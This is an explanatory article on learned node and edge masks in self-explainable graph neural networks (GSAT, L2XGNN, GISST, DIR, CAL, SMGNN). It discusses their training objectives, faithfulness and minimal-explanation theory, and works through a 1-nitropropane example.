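# Learned node masks as explanations: whether the subgraph a model keeps accounts for its predictions

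## What a learned node mask is and why it is taken for an explanation

A learned node mask is a list of numbers, one for each node of a graph, that marks which nodes a machine-learning model uses for a prediction and which it ignores. The model learns to produce the mask in the same training that teaches it to predict. The model's designers present the kept nodes to the user as the reason for the prediction, for example as the atoms that made the model classify a molecule as toxic or the accounts that made it flag a payment.

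The models are mostly graph neural networks (GNNs), which Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes as the default choice for data made up of things joined by relations. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, list power-grid analysis, health forecasting and drug discovery among the serious uses, and warn that a wrong explanation can hide a model's use of a protected attribute or lead scientists to pursue the wrong cause. Neither problem can be detected from accuracy figures.

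### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule can be treated as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For example, 1-nitropropane is a chain of three carbon atoms with a nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) attached to carbon 3. Hydrogen atoms are left out by convention, so the graph has six nodes and five edges.

Each node has features, a short vector that describes it. In this example, the vector has three entries, one each for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The entry for the atom's element is 1 and the others are 0. Real models also include features such as the atom's charge and whether it is in a ring.

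A GNN computes by message passing. In each round, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them in a way that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and updates its own vector with the result. Learned weights transform the vectors along the way in a real network. The barest version, which only adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own, is enough to show the effect:

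| Atom | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Carbon 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (7, 1, 0) |
| Carbon 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 4) |
| Oxygen 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Oxygen 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

After two rounds, carbon 3 has a 2 in its oxygen slot even though no oxygen is bonded to it, because information about oxygen reached it through the nitrogen. Carbon 1 is three bonds from the nitrogen, so its vector still matches that of the end of a plain carbon chain. The number of rounds limits how far away the information in a node's vector can come from, but within that range the vector soon describes other nodes as well, which causes a good deal of trouble for masks.

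In node classification, the network uses the final vectors to predict a label for each node. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a social network in which the model predicts that a person will take up basketball, because many of his friends enjoy ball games. In graph classification, the network first merges all the node vectors into one, a step called the readout, and then predicts a single label for the whole graph. MUTAG, a standard dataset for graph classification, contains 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium.

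The running example is an invented graph-classification task in which a molecule is positive if it contains a nitro group. One round of message passing is enough for this task, because the network can then detect a nitro group as a node vector with at least 1 in the nitrogen slot and at least 2 in the oxygen slot. In this molecule, only the nitrogen's vector, (1, 1, 2), qualifies.

### The mask and the two-part model

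With the atoms ordered as in the table, the node mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) keeps the nitro group. The retained subgraph, R, consists of the nitrogen, the two oxygens and the two bonds among them. The complement, C, is everything else: the three carbons, the bonds between them, and the bond from carbon 3 to the nitrogen, which is excluded from R because carbon 3 is.

The model usually starts by giving each node a relevance score between 0 and 1, say 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 for the carbons, 0.95 for the nitrogen and 0.90 for each oxygen. A threshold of 0.5 turns these scores into the zeros and ones of the mask above. A rule that keeps the four top-scoring nodes would also include carbon 3, so the explanation depends partly on a setting someone chose. Many models predict with the scores themselves, using them as a soft mask that reduces a node's contribution without removing it.

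A self-explainable GNN builds the mask into the prediction itself. It has two parts, an extractor e and a classifier g, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues write the whole model f as

f(G) = g(e(G)).

The extractor takes the whole graph G and outputs R. It has to take the whole graph, since it cannot score an atom without processing it. The classifier takes R and outputs the label. Both parts are usually GNNs, and the classifier runs its own message passing inside R. In the example, the nitrogen's vector after one round is now (0, 1, 2) instead of (1, 1, 2), because carbon 3 no longer contributes. The test for a nitro group still succeeds, the model outputs "positive", and the user gets a picture of the molecule with three atoms highlighted. (Letters and names vary between papers. Some call the extractor a detector, or use f for one of the two parts.)

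### Masks fitted afterwards and masks learned in training

Masks of this kind were first a tool for explaining models that somebody had already finished training. GNNExplainer, the best-known example, takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and searches for a small subgraph S that would lead the GNN to the same output. It maximises the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph,

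MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model no longer changes, so H(Y) is a constant, and the search comes down to finding the S that leaves the model least uncertain when S is its only input. A cap on the size of S stops the search from returning the whole graph.

Trying every possible set of nodes is impractical, since six atoms allow 64 sets and thirty allow more than a billion. For each prediction, Ying and colleagues instead assign every edge a number between 0 and 1, multiply the graph's connections by those numbers, adjust the numbers by gradient descent, and discard the low values at the end. A second mask does the same for the node features. Penalties on the mask's total size and on intermediate values push the mask to be small and its values to be near 0 or 1.

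However, the network being explained never used the mask. It predicted from the whole molecule, and the search found, after the fact, a fragment that would have been enough for the prediction. Another fragment might have been enough too, and the network may not have relied on either. Serra and Niepert (2022), in *L2xGNN*, criticise after-the-fact methods in general on these grounds, and cite benchmark results in which such methods often did no better than random baselines on the standard measures of explanation quality. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, also report a potentially severe problem with these methods, which they trace to how such methods optimise their masks.

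GSAT, by Miao and co-authors, and L2xGNN, by Serra and Niepert, build the mask into the model itself. GSAT adds random noise to its relevance scores during training and learns to reduce the noise on the parts of the graph that are relevant to the label. In L2xGNN, one network gives every edge a weight, a solver picks the best-scoring subgraph with a fixed number of edges, and a second network passes messages along those edges only. Serra and Niepert found that L2xGNN was no less accurate on several benchmarks than networks that used the entire graph.

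Moving the mask inside the model has two consequences. The extractor is a single trained network, so it can process a new molecule in one pass without a new search. The classifier also trains on fragments from the start, whereas GNNExplainer feeds fragments to a network trained on whole graphs. But training adjusts the extractor and classifier together to predict well, which doesn't require the extractor to find the relevant substructure and the classifier to predict from it, as the highlighted picture suggests.

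### Edges, nodes and units

L2xGNN, GNNExplainer and many other methods mask edges. Whether a method masks edges or nodes can matter a lot to the reader of an explanation. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) turned images of breast tissue into graphs with cell nuclei as nodes. They connected each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, excluding any more than 50 pixels away. An explanation based on those edges would highlight by-products of this rule. They used a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes instead, because they considered cells more meaningful to a pathologist than edges drawn by a heuristic.

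Most of the theory carries over between node masks and edge masks. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues work with node scores and state that their analysis also applies to edge scores. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, work with edge scores and state that their analysis also applies to node scores. This is to be expected, since the arguments mostly depend on the form f(G) = g(e(G)) rather than on exactly what e selects.

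Dropping an edge, unlike dropping a node, leaves the features of the nodes at both ends in place. L2xGNN's classifier receives the remaining edges and the features of every node in the original graph. Suppose an edge mask keeps only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of 1-nitropropane. The three carbons are isolated, but a readout that sums over all six atoms still has a 3 in the carbon slot, so the classifier can count carbons that the explanation leaves out. Serra and Niepert's definition of a faithful explanation allows this, because it requires only that message passing use just the *structure* of the subgraph. That is a weaker guarantee than "the classifier received only R", and a user looking at the highlighted bonds could easily miss the difference.

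"Node" can also mean a unit inside the neural network, which is itself a graph of units and the connections between them. A mask over these units assigns 1 to each unit left running and 0 to each unit the researcher ablates by replacing its activation with zero or an average. The mask selects a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out some task, so it picks out a piece of the mechanism instead of a piece of the input. Research on language models uses masks in this way, which a later section covers.

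### The argument for treating the kept set as an explanation

The case for learned masks usually takes a sentence. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues put it this way when they describe the approach: the subgraph is enough, taken in isolation, to infer the prediction, and so it plays the role of an explanation. Serra and Niepert call features selected in this manner "faithful by design", because the downstream model uses no others. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, treat this as an implicit guarantee that such models offer, and ask whether they honour it. Spelled out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

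1. The classifier receives R and nothing else.
2. A prediction can depend only on what the thing making it received.
3. So R contains whatever the prediction depended on.

The argument is a good one, and nothing similar is available for GNNExplainer, where premise 1 is plainly false. But even if we grant all of it, it follows only that R *contains* what mattered. A mask that keeps the entire graph satisfies both premises and explains nothing, which is why training objectives add some pressure towards small or uninformative masks.

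Premise 1 is a claim about how the model is built, and it is often false. A soft mask that multiplies a carbon's vector by 0.05 weakens the carbon's signal without removing it. The classifier might also be given vectors that the extractor has already computed. After two rounds, the nitrogen's vector is (3, 4, 4), and the 3 in the carbon slot comes entirely from atoms that the mask drops. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) compared popular architectures against a list of safeguards for keeping the dropped part of the graph out of the prediction, and none of the self-explainable models it examined had all of them. The section on dropped nodes covers these leaks.

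Premise 2 is true of the classifier, but the user wants an explanation of the whole model's prediction, and the whole model received G. Better engineering does not make the premise true of the whole model. The design guarantees only that two graphs get the same prediction if the extractor selects the same R from both, which does not explain why the extractor selected that R.

Suppose the extractor keeps the nitro group when the molecule has at most three carbons, and keeps two of the carbons when it has more. On 1-nitropropane it keeps the nitro group, and the classifier outputs "positive". If the chain is one carbon longer, the extractor keeps two carbons instead, and the classifier outputs "negative" because it receives no nitro group. The prediction therefore depends on the length of the chain, even though the classifier never receives anything it should not. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues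 point out that even with a classifier free of leaks, the prediction can change arbitrarily if the extractor picks a different subgraph when the rest of the graph changes. At the extreme, the extractor determines the answer itself and signals it to the classifier through its choice of nodes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues call the results degenerate explanations, which a later section covers.

Defenders of the design could fairly say of some extractors that they only choose where to look, and that the evidence itself is in R. An extractor that finds nitro groups wherever they occur, and responds to nothing else, points to the evidence. But nothing in the architecture distinguishes it from the extractor that counts carbons. On 1-nitropropane the two models give the same label and highlight the same three atoms, so telling them apart requires a test on another molecule.

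### Sufficiency, necessity, faithfulness and plausibility

R is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the complement changes and R does not. The test runs the altered graph through the whole model, including the extractor, so it can catch what the argument above misses. Adding a carbon to the chain doesn't change the nitro-finding model's prediction but flips the carbon-counting model's, so the nitro group is not sufficient for the carbon-counting model.

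R is necessary if the prediction changes when R changes and the complement is left alone. If one of the oxygens is replaced with a carbon, the nitro-finding model correctly switches from "positive" to "negative". R can have one of the two properties, sufficiency and necessity, without the other. If the molecule had another nitro group on carbon 1, and the mask kept only the one on carbon 3, the kept group would be sufficient for that model but not necessary, because the other group alone would also produce a "positive" prediction.

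An explanation is faithful if it shows everything the model relied on and nothing else. Researchers usually measure this through sufficiency and necessity together. *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, by Azzolin and colleagues, gives a strict version in which the explanation R is sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and necessary if every change to R does. Practical measures sample some of the possible changes and give a score.

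Serra and Niepert object to one common way of running such tests, which rewires edges at random. Removing some bonds from a molecule and adding others can produce a chemically different compound, so a different prediction is hardly evidence against the explanation. This is a good objection to careless alterations, and it matters which changes a test allows. But it doesn't apply to the carbon-counting model, where the altered molecule is an ordinary one with a slightly longer chain and the correct label is still "positive".

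Plausibility is agreement with what people expect or have marked as correct, and it concerns the task more than the model. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer correctly identifies the NO₂ and NH₂ groups in MUTAG molecules, by which they mean that it picks out groups researchers already knew to be mutagenic. Their reported advantage over other methods, 17.1% on average and up to 43.0% on the hardest dataset, likewise measures agreement with patterns they had planted in synthetic graphs. These results are encouraging if the network learned the planted pattern, but if it learned some other cue that occurs with the pattern, an explainer that found the real cue would score badly. According to Bahi, ground-truth explanations are rarely available outside synthetic data, so it is far easier to establish that an explanation looks reasonable than that it reflects the model's computation.

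## How a model learns which nodes to keep

The training set contains only molecules and their labels, and doesn't mark which atoms form the nitro group. The extractor's scores are close to random at first. They improve as the classifier's errors are used to update the extractor's weights, while a penalty or a fixed limit stops the extractor from keeping every atom. Self-explainable GNNs differ mainly in how they pass this feedback through the mask and how they penalize or limit the nodes kept. Most of the designs date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers were still training and analyzing them in 2025 and 2026.

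### One training step

GSAT is a good example. Miao, Liu and Li mostly describe it with edge scores, but they used a node version for molecules, where they found it especially useful. Suppose 1-nitropropane, labelled "positive", comes up early in training.

1. The extractor passes messages over the whole molecule, which gives each atom a vector.
2. A small network turns each vector into a single number, and a sigmoid function squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The scores might be 0.6 for each carbon and oxygen and 0.7 for the nitrogen.
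3. The model draws a 1 or a 0 for every atom, with the score as the probability of a 1. Say carbon 2 and oxygen 2 come out as 0.
4. Each bond's weight is the product of the draws at its two ends. Only the bonds from carbon 3 to the nitrogen and from the nitrogen to oxygen 1 survive, and the classifier passes messages along those two. After one round the nitrogen's vector is (1, 1, 1), where the full molecule would give (1, 1, 2).
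5. With one oxygen missing, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of only 0.2. The label loss (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, here −log 0.2 = 1.61. With both oxygens the probability might have been 0.95 and the loss 0.05. The penalty on the scores comes on top.
6. Backpropagation works out how the total loss would change with each weight in the model, and the optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

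A larger mask value for oxygen 2 would have lowered the loss, so step 6 adjusts the extractor to score atoms like oxygen 2 higher. The absence of carbon 2 made no difference to the nitro test, so the label loss exerts no steady pull on its score, and only the penalty acts on it. Over many draws and many molecules the two kinds of atom drift apart. (Step 4 removes bonds only, so the readout can still receive a dropped atom's features, as in L2XGNN.)

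The classifier may not learn the nitro test, as this account assumes, because it learns from whatever the extractor passes on, and each adapts to the other as both change during training. In GSAT, the two share one GNN except for their last layers.

### Gradients through a yes-or-no choice

A mask of 1s and 0s causes a problem in step 6. Suppose the model used a threshold of 0.5 instead of random draws, and oxygen 2 had a score of 0.45. A small change in the extractor's weights might raise the score to 0.46, but the mask, the prediction and the loss would be unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero all the way up to the threshold, even though keeping the oxygen would correct the prediction. Drawing a 1 or a 0 at random doesn't help by itself, because the draw also jumps between two values.

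The simplest solution is a soft mask, which scales each node's message by its mask value. Raising the oxygen's value from 0.45 to 0.46 raises its message from 45% to 46% of full strength, and the loss changes smoothly.

Gumbel-softmax sampling, which GSAT uses, keeps the randomness but softens the draw. For a node with score p, the model takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

α = σ( [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ ),

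where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a setting called the temperature. The extractor's weights affect p but not u, so the gradient can pass through p while u supplies the chance. Take p = 0.9. If u is 0.3, then α is 0.79 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. If u is 0.05, the two values are 0.32 and 0.0006. At any temperature, α lands above one half with probability p. Low temperatures give nearly hard masks but very uneven gradients. Miao, Liu and Li left the temperature at 1 without tuning it, so the zeros and ones in step 3 were a simplification, and in practice most of GSAT's training draws are fractions.

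With a straight-through gradient, the model rounds the mask to zeros and ones when it predicts, but computes the gradient as if it had used the soft values. The classifier therefore trains on hard masks, but the gradient is for a different function from the one the model computed. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues report a case where this lowered accuracy, although they were not rounding a node mask. They used a small network to combine the outputs of a self-explainable GNN and a simple linear model, and rounded those outputs. On one synthetic task, accuracy was 95% when the outputs were left soft, 65% when they were rounded with straight-through gradients, and 100% when the temperature was lowered gradually during training.

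Selecting the k highest-scoring items, usually called top-k selection, blocks the gradient just as a threshold does, since a small change in the scores rarely changes which k are highest. L2XGNN has to deal with this, because its solver returns a hard choice of edges. Serra and Niepert estimate the missing gradient by running the solver twice. The first run uses the edge weights θ plus some random noise ε. The method then looks at how the loss would respond to each entry of the mask Z, shifts the weights accordingly, and solves again:

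θ′ = θ − λ · (gradient of the loss with respect to Z)

estimated gradient for θ = [ solve(θ + ε) − solve(θ′ + ε) ] / λ

Suppose k is 2, and the noisy weights in 1-nitropropane are 0.2 and 0.3 for the carbon–carbon bonds, 0.8 for the carbon–nitrogen bond, 0.9 for the bond to oxygen 1 and 0.7 for the bond to oxygen 2. (The two oxygens are in identical positions, so only the noise makes their weights differ.) The first run keeps the carbon–nitrogen bond and the bond to oxygen 1. Say the gradient is +0.01 for the carbon–nitrogen bond, meaning that it slightly hurts the prediction, and −0.02 for the bond to oxygen 2, which the first run left out. With λ = 10, the shifted weights of those bonds are 0.7 and 0.9, so the second run keeps the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Subtracting the second run's mask from the first's and dividing by 10 gives +0.1 for the carbon–nitrogen bond and −0.1 for the bond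 to oxygen 2. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight of the carbon–nitrogen bond and raises that of the bond to oxygen 2, as we would want. At test time the model leaves out the noise.

The method works with any solver, so designers can require the subgraph to have a particular shape. In the connected version of L2XGNN, the solver starts from the heaviest edge and repeatedly adds the heaviest edge that touches those already chosen. Serra and Niepert found that connected subgraphs gave better explanations for chemical compounds. However, solving an optimisation problem in every forward pass slows the model down.

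### Penalties on size

None of these gradient methods gives the model a reason to drop anything. That has to come from the loss.

GISST, which Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, uses a soft mask and two penalties. For n scores p₁ to pₙ the loss is

label loss + λ₁ · (1/n) Σ pᵢ + λ₂ · (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

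The first penalty is the average score, which is the same for a decisive mask with three atoms at 1 and three at 0 as for a vague one with all six at 0.5. The second penalty is the entropy of each score. It is 0.693 for a score of 0.5, 0.325 for 0.9, and zero for 0 or 1, so minimising it pushes scores towards those extremes. Lin and colleagues print the entropy term without its minus signs, but minimising that version would drive every score to 0.5, so the effect they describe requires the form given here.

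GISST scores edges and node features. Its extractor computes an edge's score directly from the raw features of the two end nodes, with no message passing first. If the only node feature is the element, every carbon–carbon bond in every molecule gets the same score. To explain an individual prediction, Lin and colleagues therefore also compute the gradient of that prediction's loss with respect to the scores. When the label depends on the shape of a subgraph and all nodes have the same features, the extractor cannot distinguish the edges that matter. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues left GISST out of two of their synthetic tests for this reason.

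Their own model, SMGNN (Simple Modular GNN, 2025), combines GISST's penalties with an extractor like GSAT's, which does pass messages before scoring. It trains for ten passes through the data before the penalties start. Even so, an average-score penalty can push all the scores towards zero, and then almost no signal reaches the classifier and almost no gradient comes back. When the average score in a batch falls below two billionths, SMGNN adds a term that pushes the scores up again. The need for this term suggests that the label loss and the size penalty are hard to balance.

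### Penalties on information

GSAT starts from a different idea, the information bottleneck. Its aim is a subgraph R that has as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the input graph G:

minimise −I(R; Y) + β · I(R; G),

where I is mutual information and β sets the trade-off. A large subgraph is acceptable here as long as it gives away little about the particular graph it came from.

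Neither quantity is practical to compute, so Miao, Liu and Li replace each with a bound. The first becomes the ordinary label loss. For the second, they compare the extractor's random draws with those of a reference process that ignores the graph's content and keeps every item with the same probability r. The draws are independent, so the comparison splits into one cost per score:

cost(p) = p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r)).

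If an atom's score equals r, its presence in the sample gives no information about the molecule and adds no penalty. The further the score is from r in either direction, the more information the draw gives.

| Score p | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.357 |

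The penalty in the right-hand column pulls scores towards r, so it does not necessarily favour small explanations. At r = 0.7, the penalty for a score of 0 is more than three times the penalty for a score of 1. For 1-nitropropane, the total penalty is 1.07 if the nitro group is kept at 1 and the carbons are left at 0.7, 2.14 if all six atoms are kept at 1, and 4.68 if the nitro group is kept at 1 and the carbons are set to 0. An atom that GSAT ignores therefore stays at 0.7 and still appears in about seven draws out of ten. *i-WiViG* (2025), on graph networks for images, describes the same balance for edges: the penalty is lowest when every weight equals r, and the label loss raises the critical weights above r.

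So a threshold of 0.5, which worked for the scores in the previous section, would return the whole molecule here. Miao, Liu and Li rank the items by score and take the top ones, up to a limit if the user needs one. For their figures, they also rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This makes the highlighting easier to read, but a graph with scores between 0.70 and 0.72 will show as much contrast as one with scores between 0.7 and 1.

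The default final value of r was 0.5 for MUTAG and one synthetic dataset, and 0.7 for the others. Training starts at r = 0.9, where the penalty for a score of 1 is only 0.105, and r falls by 0.1 every ten passes through the data until it reaches that final value.

Random sampling can make the scores much better at identifying the edges that matter. Miao, Liu and Li tested this on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset in which each graph consists of a small motif attached to a larger base. The motif alone determines the label, but in the training data a particular base accompanies each motif with probability b, so the base is a misleading clue. They measured how well the scores ranked the motif's edges above the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. At b = 0.5, GSAT scored 79.8. It scored 66.0 without the information penalty, and 59.6 with the penalty but with the edge scores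 used directly, without sampling. With a different underlying GNN, the full method and the version without sampling were much closer, at 83.3 and 79.7, so the size of the benefit depends a lot on the network. These figures measure agreement with the planted motif, not prediction accuracy, which the penalty did not always improve. At b = 0.9, GSAT was 44.2% accurate with the penalty and 49.8% without it, although both figures varied by more than five points between runs.

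GSAT also comes with a theorem, though I would not rely on it heavily. If some subgraph R* determines the label through an invertible function, apart from independent noise, then R* is an optimal solution of the bottleneck objective for any β from 0 to 1.

The function must be invertible, meaning that the label must also determine the subgraph. Even the nitro task fails this condition, because only the positive label corresponds to a particular subgraph, a nitro group. The theorem also allows other solutions that are equally good.

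Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, apply the bottleneck to the nodes themselves. Each node gets a score p and a draw λ that is 1 with probability p, and the model replaces the node's vector h with

z = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the node vectors. A dropped atom keeps its place in the molecule, but its vector is now noise. The model then compares the result with a set of learned prototypes for each class. The vectors h come from message passing over the whole graph, so the leak through already computed vectors remains.

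### Fixed ratios and borrowed complements

Another option is to fix the size in advance and train for something else. DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a set fraction K of each graph. During training it pairs the kept part of one graph with complements from other graphs. If Lₛ is the label loss with complement s, the objective is

average of Lₛ + λ · variance of Lₛ.

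Suppose one candidate subgraph gives a loss of 0.3 with either of two complements, and another gives 0.1 with the first and 0.5 with the second. Both average 0.3, but the variance is 0 for the first candidate and 0.04 for the second, so DIR favours the first. The reasoning is that a real cause of the label, unlike a coincidental clue, should predict it with any complement.

In Miao, Liu and Li's tests on Spurious-Motif, DIR ranked the motif's edges about as well as GSAT at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, but dropped to 49.1, roughly chance, at b = 0.9. GSAT is their own method, and they report that they could not quite match DIR's published accuracy even after extensive tuning. In 2026, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues studied GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with node scores. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, ordinary training gave accuracies of 94.7% for GSAT, 89.9% for SMGNN and 41.8% for DIR, and DIR's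 accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. On MUTAG, the three were within five points of each other.

CAL, also from 2022, borrows complements too, but it has no fixed ratio. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, write its loss with three terms:

label loss from R + β · KL(prediction from C ‖ uniform) + γ · label loss from R with C′.

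KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and C′ is a complement from a different graph. The second term trains the model to get no useful information from the complement. With two classes, the penalty is 0 for a 50–50 prediction from the carbons alone and 0.368 for a 90–10 prediction, calculated as in the GSAT table. The third term trains the model to predict "positive" from the nitro group when it is combined with another molecule's complement. In practice, the swap can use vectors the network has already computed for other graphs in the batch, without building a new molecule.

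No term in any of these losses measures faithfulness directly. The label loss compares the output with the correct answer, and the penalties concern the size of the mask, the values in it or the information it lets through. DIR and CAL come closest because they, like sufficiency, concern what happens when the complement changes. But CAL swaps the complement after the extractor has chosen R, and the extractor does not choose again. For example, the training data for the carbon-counting model from the previous section might contain no nitro compounds with more than three carbons. If CAL combines the nitro group with the vectors of a longer chain, the classifier still outputs "positive", which satisfies the third term. But given the corresponding molecule as input, the whole model would keep two carbons and output "negative". Tai and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to select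 the same nodes again when R is the only input. That is closer to a test of the whole model, and a later section returns to it.

### What sets the size of the explanation

A size penalty grows with each node kept, so a node stays if it lowers the label loss by more than it adds to the penalty. In GSAT, raising a node's score from r to 1 adds β log(1/r). Miao, Liu and Li set β to one divided by the number of edges, which is 0.2 for 1-nitropropane, so the added penalty is 0.07 at r = 0.7 and 0.14 at r = 0.5. Losing an oxygen raised the label loss by 1.56 in the training step above, so the model keeps the oxygens at either setting. It would keep a carbon that lowered the loss by 0.1 at r = 0.7 but not at r = 0.5. The same model, trained on the same data, could therefore highlight three atoms or four depending on r, which has nothing to do with chemistry.

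Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues note that a model with a penalty weight of zero can predict correctly while giving uninformative explanations, and that too large a weight produces compact but useless explanations because the model never becomes accurate. Tai and colleagues measured the effect of large weights on SMGNN using BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a five-node cycle or a house-shaped motif. Accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weaker penalties, then fell to about 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues had used an overall weight of 0.001 for SMGNN in their experiments. Accuracy therefore gives little guidance for choosing among a wide range of weights.

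A kept ratio sets the subgraph's size more openly, but it doesn't depend on how much of the graph is relevant. Serra and Niepert chose L2XGNN's ratio from 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 according to accuracy on held-out data. They avoided lower values because accuracy suffered and the subgraphs stopped being meaningful. A ratio of 0.4 happens to suit 1-nitropropane, where it keeps two of the five bonds, exactly enough for the nitro group. In a thirty-bond molecule with one nitro group, it keeps twelve bonds, at least ten of which are outside the group. The same effect appears in their results on BA-2Motifs, where the connected version found 90% of the motif's edges, but only about half of the edges it kept belonged to the motif. DIR has the same limitation, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found that a badly chosen K can lead the model to encode the label in its choice of nodes.

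GISST penalises size and GSAT penalises information, but Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show that this difference largely disappears once the scores become hard, which means 0 or 1 for GISST and r or 1 for GSAT. If |R| is the number of kept edges and |E| the number of edges in the graph, GISST's penalty becomes λ|R| / |E| and GSAT's becomes λ|R| log(1/r). For a given graph, both are a constant times the number of edges kept, so among subgraphs that give the right label, both losses favour the smallest.

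## The smallest subgraph that gives the same answer

If the common penalties amount to counting what the mask keeps, a perfectly trained model should output the smallest subgraph that still gives the right label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025 and then examined how much a user can learn about the model from such a subgraph, which depends heavily on the rule behind the labels. The subgraph is a nearly ideal explanation for a rule like "contains a nitro group", but users learn almost nothing from it for some other rules that are just as short.

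### Minimal explanations

For a model f and a graph G, a subgraph R is a minimal explanation of the prediction f(G) if

1. R is part of G, or all of it,
2. f(R) = f(G), and
3. no smaller subgraph of G also gets the prediction f(G).

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues use this name in the conference version of their paper, while an earlier version uses "trivial explanation" instead. "Smaller" can mean fewer nodes, fewer edges or both. In condition 2, the whole model, including the extractor, processes the fragment R as if it were a complete input.

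For the nitro-finding model and 1-nitropropane, the only minimal explanation is the nitro group. Removing any of its atoms changes the prediction to "negative", and adding carbon 3 makes the subgraph bigger without changing the prediction. For propane, a plain chain of three carbons, the model predicts "negative". Each of its carbons is a minimal explanation, because the model also predicts "negative" for a single carbon.

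### Why the losses lead there

The theorem has three assumptions:

- All the extractor's scores are hard.
- The classifier g, applied directly to any graph, outputs that graph's true label.
- The whole model f, which is g applied to the extractor's output, also gives every graph its true label.

Under these assumptions, the expected loss over all data is lowest exactly when the extractor returns a minimal explanation for every graph. This holds for the losses of GISST, GSAT, and some methods related to GSAT that share its penalty.

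Since f is always right, the label loss is already as low as it can go, so only the penalty is left to reduce. With hard scores, the penalty is a constant times the size of R, as the previous section showed. The loss is therefore lowest for the smallest R from which the classifier still outputs the true label y.

The definition uses f(R), while the classifier computes g(R). Both f and g give every graph its true label, so they agree on R, and f(R) = g(R) = y = f(G). If some smaller R′ also had f(R′) = f(G), then g(R′) would equal y as well, and the extractor could have returned R′ for a lower penalty. Conversely, if the extractor always returns minimal explanations, no choice with a lower penalty preserves the labels.

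With r = 0.5, GSAT's penalty is 0.14 per kept atom, which comes to 0.42 for the nitro group of 1-nitropropane and 0.83 for the whole molecule. Keeping only two atoms would reduce the penalty to 0.28, but the classifier would then output "negative".

### When the assumptions fail

"Every graph" in the theorem includes fragments, so the theorem requires each fragment to have a true label. This isn't a problem in the invented nitro task, because the rule applies to three loose atoms as well as to a molecule. But the labels in MUTAG describe the mutagenic effect of whole compounds, and it isn't clear what the true label of half a ring would be. Real datasets rarely define labels for fragments.

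The 2025 theorem's most important assumption is that the classifier already follows the true rule. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2026 and found that the same losses can reach their minimum with a one-node explanation unrelated to the task, provided that the extractor picks a different node for each label. One node adds less to the loss than the three atoms of a nitro group. So the theorem describes the best a model can do when the assumption holds, and no term in the loss enforces it. A later section covers these label-encoding explanations.

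Hard scores are also less common in practice than the theory assumes. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues trained GSAT and SMGNN on RedBlueNodes, a synthetic task using random graphs of 10 to 100 nodes. Each node is red or blue, and the label is positive if there are at least as many red nodes as blue. Both models were 99% accurate, but GSAT gave most edges a score close to r, which was 0.3 here, and SMGNN gave almost all edges similar scores. Applying a threshold to such scores will always return some subgraph, but there is little reason to regard it as the model's explanation.

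Weak penalties cause a different problem by leaving redundant material in the explanation. In the theorem, any penalty weight above zero prevents this, because accuracy is assumed to be perfect and even a tiny reduction in the penalty counts. Real training is less exact. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that this redundancy leads models that differ only in their random seed to give inconsistent explanations. The redundancy was hard to eliminate, although combining several models reduced the harm.

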